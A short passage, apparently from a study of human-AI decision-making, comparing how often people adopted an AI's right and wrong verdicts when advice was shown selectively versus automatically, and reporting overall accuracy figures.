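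That comparison is not quite fair, because selective advice reached only people who had already given the opposite answer. In final answers across all the pairs, however, people given selective advice agreed with 96% of the AI's right verdicts and 38% of its wrong ones, both higher than when advice came with every pair. On about a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the person had independently made the same mistake as the AI, so the system showed nothing and gave no second chance to answer. Each person had only three pairs that the AI got wrong in each condition, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the higher error rate on those pairs was statistically significant.

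Overall accuracy with selective advice was 93.2%, not significantly different from accuracy with automatic advice and only slightly above the AI's own 92.5%.
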